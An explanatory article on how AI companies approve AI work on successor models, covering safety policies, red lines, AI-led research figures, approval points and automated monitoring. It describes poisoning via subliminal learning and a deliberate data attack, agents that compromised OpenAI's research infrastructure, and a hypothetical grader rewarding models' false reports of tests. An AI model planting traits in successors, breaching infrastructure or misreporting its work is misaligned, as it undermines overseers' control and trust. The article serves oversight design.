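# Authorization procedures for AI-assisted development of successor models

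## AI systems that help build their successors

Authorization procedures for AI-assisted development are the rules an AI company uses to decide what work its existing models may do on their successors and who must approve that work first. Until a few years ago there was little to decide, because people did nearly all the work of building a large AI model. At the leading companies, models now write most of the code, run experiments, and produce or grade much of the material used to train later models.

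A successor model is a later model whose design, training data, training code, grading or testing an earlier model helped to produce. Successors are usually discussed in terms of recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others reserve the term for AI that does the whole job on its own. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was using the broad sense when he called self-improvement "a present phenomenon" in a remark to TIME, quoted in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. Nobody has announced self-improvement in the strict sense. Approval matters well before that point, though, because a model that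 writes even a modest share of the training code can put a flaw into its successor.

### How a frontier model is made

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Companies build them in overlapping stages and now use AI in every one.

The company first collects enormous quantities of text, code and images, then discards what is useless or harmful. Language models do much of the discarding. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes companies using these models at massive scale to filter training data. The report came out of a closed workshop in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Models also write training data. In *Lecture 7* of a course on training methods, Nathan Lambert explains that this synthetic data took over from human data in the later stages of training because it was cheaper and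 quicker to get. It worked only once models reached about GPT-4's ability, because earlier ones were too unreliable.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across that data. Pretraining is the classic example of a training run, a continuous process of adjusting a model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) on a fixed plan and budget of computing power. Small savings matter a great deal at this scale, and AI finds some of them. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an agent (a model that can take many actions in a row towards a goal) that rewrites algorithms to improve them. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that these include algorithms for training the models that AlphaEvolve runs on.

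In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks are set in "environments", small simulated workspaces with a problem to solve and a way to check the result. At Toner and colleagues' workshop, one company employee described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new environments, far more than one person could have built.

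A successor model's answers have to be graded during training. A program can check a sum, but it cannot easily tell whether an answer was honest. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI usually evaluates a model's actions against a written description of the behaviour the company wants. The successor learns whatever the grader rewards, so it can learn bad behaviour that the grader fails to notice.

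The company then tests what the model can do and how it behaves, and here too a model often judges the results. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account from Anthropic by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, charts how often Claude succeeds at coding tasks, as judged by another Claude.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, including before any public release. At this stage, the company uses the new model to help develop its successor. At Anthropic, for instance, Claude automatically reviews proposed changes to the company's code for bugs and security flaws before the changes are merged.

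After a model is released, outsiders can use it to build their own models. Anthropic briefly tried to limit this. Willison (2026) quotes the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the document Anthropic published about the models and their tests. It described hidden measures to make Claude less effective at requests about building frontier language models. Anthropic expected the measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It withdrew the policy after researchers protested.

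### Policies, thresholds and safety cases

A frontier safety policy is a company's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, these policies generally require the company to have certain protections in place before going further. The companies write the rules themselves and can change them. Pachocki wants the rules to become mandatory safety bars for continued development, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

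The "if" in such a rule is a capability threshold, a level of ability, set in advance, at which the policy requires further safeguards or evidence. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), preliminary evidence on 7 August 2026 suggested that its Astra model might have "critical" hacking abilities under the Preparedness Framework, and the company confined work on the model to more secure research environments. Even with a threshold set in advance, someone must judge whether a model has reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

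A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specified activity is acceptably safe. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power used safety cases long before AI companies became interested in them. A team that wants a model to write training code for its successor would state the main claim, that this use will not let hidden faults into the successor. It would then break that claim into smaller ones, for example that the model rarely produces such faults and that reviewers would catch the ones it does produce. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, perhaps from an exercise in which someone deliberately plants faults and counts how many the reviewers find. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. With a threshold alone, work may continue until a test finds something alarming, so a weak test that misses a problem can be mistaken for evidence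 of safety.

### The Beijing red line

The demand that a human approve AI self-improvement can be traced fairly precisely to the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. At the first meeting, in England in October 2023, participants recommended setting red lines for AI but did not yet define them. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, they also wanted developers of the most advanced models to satisfy regulators, both during training and before deployment, that their systems would not cross those lines.

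The second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, set out five red lines for AI. The first in its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human ...". The signatories added that this includes "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", which covers successor models. The other four red lines concern power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed the statement, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs.

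The statement calls for both human approval and human assistance, so a person who only signs off on a training run that AI has designed and carried out would meet half of the requirement. It also covers what a system "should be able to" do, which rules out the ability as well as the act. To comply, a company would have to make sure that its model could not do the work alone, rather than just supervise a model that could.

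The signatories did not specify which human should approve, what that person should know, or how small an improvement could go ahead without approval. They wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, and they made developers responsible for showing that their systems would stay within the red lines. On the second day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' own account, reports that the officials were enthusiastic. A further meeting in Venice, described in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, dealt with enforcement. None of this binds a company, but the phrase "explicit human approval" set a standard for judging later practice, and *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*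 (2025) addressed the same concern by proposing safeguards inside the companies.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Two and a half years after Beijing, the two companies that have published the most about their own practice say that AI does a large part of the work and people choose the work's direction.

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark concede that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the number of lines, not their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat high.

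The experiments are better evidence than the line counts because they separate carrying out a task from choosing one. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open research problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the known floor and ceiling on performance in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

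A third test went after judgement itself. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions at which a researcher had gone off on a detour, showed Claude only what came before, and asked for the next step. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred the model's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time with Mythos Preview, against 51% with the best model of five months earlier. These were moments at which the human had chosen badly, however. On 127 others, where the human's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. So the gain is real, but a long way from showing that Claude picks research directions as well as the people it works with, and the company itself still sees large gaps in how Claude chooses goals. (It has since published an index of how much of its research AI leads, in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the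 pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.)

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. An hour of agent time is not necessarily worth an hour of a researcher's, and agents still needed a good deal of steering. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

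Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote was high-level planning. People set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In the week after the August restrictions on Astra, the computing power that went to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed. An approval rule that applies to one named model may therefore mostly move the work to other models.

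### Whether the process will compound

AI speeds up AI research, but people disagree about whether each round of faster research makes the next round faster still. This idea dates back at least to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion".

Much of the disagreement is about how Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, applies. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job goes faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, the whole job goes about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the overall speedup could not exceed 10, because the remaining tenth would take as long as before. For progress to keep compounding, *p* has to keep rising towards 1.

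Toner and colleagues describe four ways progress might unfold, which differ mostly in *p*. In the first, AI takes over more and more of the work until nothing limits it, and progress explodes. In the second, automation also spreads, but each round of research yields too little to sustain the next, and progress fizzles out. In the third, some tasks are never automated, and they limit the pace of everything else. In the fourth, people keep finding new kinds of work that only they can do, so the human share of the work doesn't shrink. The workshop found that evidence may not settle in advance which of these will happen, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. For example, one side may see a task that AI fails at today as a permanent bottleneck, while the other expects AI to master it soon.

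Nathan Lambert made the sceptical case earlier in 2026 in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects. He argues that recursive self-improvement requires models to keep producing better models in a closed loop, with each generation bringing larger gains than the last and no friction eroding those gains. Lambert grants that models are becoming central to development, but he expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

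Some of that friction arises because AI can optimise only narrow targets. Agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best researchers balance many aims at once, and a better score does not always mean a model that people find more useful. Adding agents also becomes less helpful as their number grows. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but fewer people can keep thirty or forty busy, and hardly anyone could think up three hundred tasks a day. The agents are also much alike, so extra ones tend to repeat each other's ideas. Lambert adds, as a lesser point, that people will keep fighting over computing power. Yang, a researcher quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), raises the related concern that AI is still poor at evaluating its own results, and that the loop may stop after one round if the AI cannot tell good work from bad.

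Anthropic replies that most progress in AI is incremental and comes from the trying, breaking and fixing that Claude already does well, so the company would see compounding acceleration even if Claude never acquired good research taste. That does not quite follow, because letting each researcher steer ten times as much work speeds up research only once. For the gain to compound, the next model has to raise the multiple again. Favaro and Clark concede that human code review has already become a bottleneck. Lambert's point about crowding, however, depends on a person having to assign the tasks, and in the supervision experiment the agents designed every experiment themselves.

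The best outside evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks with internal data and about fifteen interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises its findings: Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

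Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the result as a sign that, on a naive extrapolation, full self-improvement could be less than a year away. The doubling shows that AI speeds up research, but it does not support that conclusion on its own, because compounding would require the speedup itself to grow from one generation of models to the next. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where Lambert would expect gains. Still, a doubled pace with no apparent bottleneck is hard to reconcile with nearly linear progress, and it makes the sceptical forecast harder to defend than when Lambert wrote.

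A company can decide how to control the work without settling this first, because in Lambert's version, too, models help to build their successors every day. The first question is who should approve a material contribution, meaning AI work large or sensitive enough to change a successor's capabilities, behaviour or safety evidence. Approval also needs an approval point, a step in the process that may not begin or continue until named people have agreed. The second question is what belongs in the approval file, the documents and data those people have in front of them when they decide. The third is how the company finds work that nobody approved, which is hard without a provenance record of which model, person and process produced each piece of code or data.

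## When an AI contribution needs approval

The definition of a material contribution must cover less than all AI work but more than the work AI does entirely alone. At a company where AI writes most of the code, people required to approve every AI contribution would have too much to review and would soon approve work without reading it. A rule limited to work AI does entirely alone would, according to Anthropic's figures, cover nothing. Four tests could help set the definition: how much of the work AI does, how much that work speeds up progress, how sensitive a part of the successor it touches, and how free the AI was from human direction. The tests often give conflicting results, and the two that come with numbers are the least useful for judging a particular piece of work.

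### The share of work that AI does

The most developed scale for this is in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI splits the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge, and rates each task from 0 to 5. (O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to study automation. Its description of a computer scientist's job is too vague to help here.)

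| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Not used | Adds nothing | Everything |
| 1: Marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Work as they did before |
| 2: Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of the driving and review everything |
| 3: Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and fit the pieces together |
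| 4: Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
| 5: Autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

In September 2026 Anthropic applied the scale to itself, as one of three measurements meant to show the public how fast AI is developing inside the companies. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none was fully autonomous. Anthropic will publish the figures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

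How far to trust the result depends on the method. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels.

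Claude largely rated its own independence. Using a separate copy as the evaluator helps a little, but both copies are likely to misread the same records in the same way. Epoch AI also calls its ratings "quite subjective", which matters most at the boundary between levels 3 and 4. At least 64% of Anthropic's work was at level 3, just below that boundary, so a slightly more generous reading of "leads" could raise the 26% figure considerably. The trend since February is harder to dispute than that figure.

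The share of work has a worse problem as a trigger for approval. Requiring approval from level 3 up would cover more than nine-tenths of the work at Anthropic, while requiring it only at level 5 would cover none. Starting at level 4 would cover a quarter, which looks manageable, but a task isn't more consequential because it is at level 4 rather than level 2. Claude might lead the rewriting of an internal dashboard and only assist with the code that scores a successor's honesty, yet the assistance would matter far more. Epoch AI also warns that future AI may make progress by routes very different from today's human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

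### The effect on the pace of progress

A contribution might instead be material if it makes AI progress noticeably faster. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold of this kind for the company as a whole. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that the threshold is met if progress is at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, or Anthropic expects it to be, and AI is a plausible cause.

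The nearest thing to an outside measurement of Anthropic's rate of progress is METR's autumn study inside the company, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and compared growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025. The new rate was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate drops to 1.4 when all developers' models are included. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

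If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, as METR guesses, then progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that go into training) does not explain the change, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80% figure along with other material, which METR says was to avoid helping other developers. Researchers at both organisations had the full evidence and were still quite uncertain how to interpret it.

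Companies can ask staff how much AI speeds them up more easily than they can measure progress directly, but the two figures are not interchangeable. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, shows why a doubling of progress requires a much larger speedup of the researchers. She treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency gains that researchers find, so the growth rates of the two add. If compute and efficiency used to contribute equally to growth, and compute keeps growing as before, efficiency has to grow three times as fast as it did for the overall growth rate to double. If efficiency used to contribute twice as much as compute, it has to grow two and a half times as fast.

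Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour *L* and experimental computing power *C* matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to √(*LC*). If *C* is unchanged, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's part in it, she gets a range of about 4 to 9 times the labour. She then raises her estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Staff at Anthropic informally report a speedup of about 12 times with internal models, which is consistent with her estimate.

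Estimates of the productivity gain needed to double a company's overall pace vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to Anthropic's earlier claim that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing. Applied to the fourfold gain in the title, that means about 40 times. Redwood's own guess is about 5 times, and it understands the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to imply about 8. With estimates from 5 to 40, a company cannot infer its overall pace from how productive its researchers feel. Those feelings are also shaky evidence of actual productivity. In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but put the change in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

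Developers can also easily be vague about a pace threshold when their estimate is close to it. Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be above it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. By 10 November, Anthropic had decided that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company based this decision on expected future models and its general rate of progress, not on anything current models had done.

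A company-wide doubling is a good reason to tighten the rules for everyone. But it is the sum of thousands of contributions and becomes visible months after most of them have gone into a model, so someone deciding today whether an agent may rewrite part of a training pipeline can't use the index to measure the effect of that one change.

### Why training compute is a poor trigger

Rules on AI often rely on training compute, because a company can calculate it before a run begins and outsiders can estimate it from the chips involved. California's frontier AI law, for example, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. An approval rule could use the same threshold and require a signature for AI work on any model above it.

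Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there points out that Kaplan said "most", so the very largest Claude models may have used more. Even so, a 10^26 trigger would have missed much of the AI-assisted development at one of the leading companies.

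Any fixed threshold also becomes less effective over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations to train would need about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and under 3 × 10^24 after two years. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but would need to know the rate of improvement to do it well, and AI is now changing that rate.

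Training compute thresholds have a more basic problem as a test for approving AI contributions, which updating them would not fix. Training compute measures the size of the successor's training run, not what an earlier model did to prepare it. If an AI agent invents a more efficient training algorithm, the company can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a highly material contribution moves the successor further below the threshold.

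Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, avoids part of this problem because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger runs. Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve in reply, but sees three drawbacks to basing limits on loss. The important limitation for approvals is that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to write code, solve science problems and behave honestly. A faulty AI-written grader could therefore alter all of these behaviors without changing the loss.

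Limiting compute can still help slow a whole company down. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the total computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They want a definition that companies cannot escape by relabelling their work and that experts can apply consistently, and they would rather count a harmless activity by mistake than let a harmful one through. They also treat activities that use little computing power as negligible. Ignoring these activities is sensible for a cap on total compute, but a set of experiments with lists of numbers showed that it would be a serious mistake in an approval rule.

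### The sensitivity of the part it touches

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues published *Subliminal Learning*, a study of how one model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded every answer that was not a plain list. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, which means they trained it a little further. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the lists mentioned no animals.

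The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. The researchers started with a "teacher" model that had become broadly hostile after training on insecure code. They again had it write lists of numbers, and this time they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A "student" model trained on the rest gave harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from normal teachers. The effect also appeared when the teachers wrote code or worked through math problems. A model that saw the lists only in its prompt, without training on them, did not pick up the trait, and AI classifiers that inspected the data could not reliably detect it.

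A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the student begins with parameters θ and the teacher has parameters θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. For any input, the two models' outputs differ by roughly *J*Δ, where *J* is the matrix that describes how outputs change with parameters. When the student takes a small training step to imitate the teacher, its parameters move by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between that movement and Δ is proportional to the squared length ‖*J*Δ‖², so it cannot be negative. The step therefore moves the student towards the teacher's trait, or at worst perpendicular to that direction, whether the input concerns owls, insecure code or lists of numbers. The argument requires a shared starting point, because a student that began elsewhere would have a different *J* and the overlap would no longer be a squared length.

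The experiments support this. Traits generally did not pass between models with different origins. They did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which the researchers understood to share a starting point.

Later work suggests that accidental transfer may be easy to disrupt but intentional transfer may not be, which is a problem for a company that worries about models deliberately shaping their successors. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced the effect largely to a small number of places in the data where teachers with different traits would have written something different. Leaving those places out of training mostly removed the effect, and even paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov and colleagues, 2026) adapted the technique into a deliberate attack on training data. The attack worked across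 different models, and people could not filter it out even when they knew exactly how the attacker had planted it.

An approver who reads a sample of AI-written training data and finds nothing wrong has only weak evidence that the data is safe. It is more useful to know which model wrote the data, whether that model had any known faults, and whether the successor starts from the same parameters. A successor pretrained from scratch is unlikely to pick up the earlier model's faults by accident, but one built from the same pretrained base could. A provenance record has to include these facts because an approver can't learn them by reading the data.

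Other parts are sensitive for the same reason. A grader's scores determine which behaviour training will reinforce. Safety tests, and the code that summarises them, determine what people believe about the finished model. Monitoring and access controls determine whether anyone can stop an agent that misbehaves. A contribution of a few lines to any of these can matter, and a fault may hide the evidence that it exists. Unlike a bad change to a data-loading script, which usually crashes something, a bad change to a dishonesty test may just produce a reassuring score.

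Sensitivity therefore works better than share or pace as the main test. Its weakness is that somebody has to list the sensitive parts. Few engineers in 2024 would have included harmless-looking numbers like those in the number-list experiments, so there is reason to doubt that any such list is complete.

### Freedom from human direction

Epoch AI's levels partly reflect who directs the work, since people make the decisions at level 3 and mostly supervise at level 4. But the scale combines several kinds of control that a company can give up separately: choosing the question, the method and the measure of success, and deciding whether to use the result. In Anthropic's supervision experiment, people chose the question and the scoring and left only the method to the AI. An agent that also chose how to score itself would need much closer scrutiny, even if it did no more of the work.

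People direct less of a model's work when its tasks are longer. Anthropic cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. In that time a model makes many choices that nobody asked it to make, and the person who receives the result may see only a summary. OpenAI's count of how often people step in during long tasks does not show how much this lack of direction matters. Where nobody stepped in, the agents may have needed no correction, or nobody may have been watching closely enough to correct them.

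How closely people direct an agent does not settle whether its work is material or harmless. An agent can spend a week on unguided experiments with a toy model, and the results will not change any successor if the company discards them. In the owl experiments, people chose every step and the trait still passed from one model to another. A busy team can also easily confuse direction with approval. An engineer who tells an agent to change a safety test has directed the work, but the company may never have agreed to the change.

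The direction test is most useful after the sensitivity test has flagged a component. It can then determine how senior the approver should be and how much checking the work needs. If AI chose both the method and the measure of success for a sensitive component, somebody outside the team should probably examine the component before it goes into the successor.

### AlphaEvolve and GPT-5.3-Codex

Two well-known cases show how much the results of the tests can differ. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, the calculations that take up most of a language model's training. This made an important kernel (a small program that runs a heavy calculation on the chip) 23% faster and cut the training time of Gemini, the family of Google models that AlphaEvolve runs on, by 1%.

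AlphaEvolve scores high on share of work for this one task, probably level 4, because it wrote and improved the solution while people set the problem and checked the outcome. It scores low on pace because a 100-day training run would finish only one day early. Amdahl's law also implies that the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of training time, so even a perfect kernel could not have saved much more.

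Sensitivity is harder to judge, because the kernel runs throughout training and an error could damage the whole model. But splitting up a matrix multiplication differently should produce the same answer, apart from tiny rounding differences, and engineers can check that by running the old and new versions side by side. People also wrote the program that scored AlphaEvolve's attempts, which limited its freedom. With a side-by-side check in place, the change is not material, because it produces the same model slightly sooner. A standing permission for such work would be enough.

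GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, is harder to judge. OpenAI called it the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Early versions helped the team debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. During testing, for instance, a researcher wanted to know how much more work the model did per turn. The model devised simple classifiers to count things like clarifying questions and users' reactions, ran them over the session logs and wrote up its conclusions.

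OpenAI gave no figure for the share of work or the effect on pace, so a rule that relied on either number could not have been applied. At the time, it judged the model to be below its policy's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Yet parts of this work are more sensitive than AlphaEvolve's kernel. A model that diagnoses its own test results helps produce the evidence people will use to judge it, and its interpretation can't be checked by running it alongside an old version, as a kernel can. If the model wrongly blames a bad result on a broken test, the people reading its explanation may well agree.

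Not everything GPT-5.3-Codex did was material. It also helped adjust the number of chips in use as demand changed, which should not affect the model's behaviour. Debugging a training run could be material or not, depending on whether it only fixes a crash or changes what the model learns. An approval rule has to apply to each of these jobs separately, because "the model helped to create itself" covers too many different jobs for anyone to sensibly approve or refuse as a single item.

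### Routine work that adds up

Approval is hard to reserve for recursive self-improvement because it involves many of the same steps as routine development. An agent that speeds up a kernel or writes a batch of training problems does the same work whether or not it is part of a recursive loop, and the loop becomes visible only across several generations of models. Some people would still prefer to limit approval this way, which would let a company put its scarce reviewers where the danger is greatest. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has tried to separate the two kinds of work.

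Permanently exempting work because it looks routine is therefore risky. A single change that cuts training time by 1% is trivial, but fifty in a row would cut it by about 40% (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6), and all fifty would pass an approval rule that applied to each change separately.

Requiring approval for every doubtful case would not solve this. Westover and Sheffield can count doubtful activities because a cap on computing power does not require anybody to read each one. Approval requires reviewers to read every case, and when AI collaborates on nine-tenths of the work, reviewers who receive all the doubtful cases will have little time for the dangerous ones.

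A better arrangement would be to give routine work standing permissions that expire. The permission for kernel changes might lapse after six months or once the changes had together saved 10% of training time, whichever came first. If the company-wide numbers show that the share of work led by AI has jumped from 1% to 26% in half a year, or that progress has doubled, the company should reopen the permissions it granted before the change, including those for work that nobody has yet had reason to call sensitive.

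## Where approval points sit in development

A company that has decided which contributions are material still has to decide when to ask for agreement. It could ask before a single action by an agent, a code change, an experiment, a training run or the internal deployment of the new model. It could also grant a standing permission, which lets a model do a class of research without asking each time. People can learn little about the effect on the successor by checking small steps and much more by checking the finished model, but by then a fault is hard to undo.

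A hypothetical case helps compare the approval points. A company trains its models with a grader that scores, among other things, whether a model honestly reported what it did. The grader is slow, so an engineer asks an agent to speed it up. The old grader read the full record of each attempt, but the agent's version reads only the model's closing summary. On a sample of 1,000 attempts, the two versions agree 980 times. In the other 20, the model reported a test it had never run, and the new grader gave it full marks, which nobody intended. If the proportion holds across ten million training attempts, the new grader will reward about 200,000 false reports.

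| Approval point | What people check | Rough frequency | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent action | One command or edit | Over a billion a month at Anthropic | The combined effect of harmless steps |
| Code change | The altered lines and their tests | Many times a day | What a model will learn from the new code |
| Experiment | The question, the agents' access and the budget | Daily or weekly | Effects that appear only at full scale |
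| Training run | The whole plan, including data and graders | A few times a year for the largest runs | Later changes to the plan |
| Internal deployment | The finished model's abilities and behaviour | Once per model or major version | Harm during training, and faults in the tests themselves |
| Standing permission | The limits on a class of work | At the grant and at each renewal | Anything harmful inside the limits |

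### Single actions

Anthropic counted more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026. Checking a billion decisions at one minute each would take about 16.7 million hours. A full-time employee works about 160 hours a month, so the company would need about 104,000 full-time reviewers. At five seconds per check, it would still need about 8,700, and five seconds is too short to judge a change to training code.

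Hiring that many people would not solve the problem, because people are bad at this kind of checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked through a coding session where the agent asked permission for each command. Anthropic's research vendor swapped one request for a clearly dangerous command, which the testers refused 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to "approval fatigue," in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they are approving.

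An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. Using both would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was arguing for a change to its product. Still, the gap is probably too large for carelessness alone to explain.

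Anthropic relies mostly on automated monitoring for its own agents. In August, the monitoring blocked about 0.002% of decisions. It also flagged about 100,000 conversations a week, of which about 50 reached a person. One employee working a 40-hour week could spend 48 minutes on each of those 50, which is enough for a serious review. But software screened out the rest, so it largely determined what anyone could object to.

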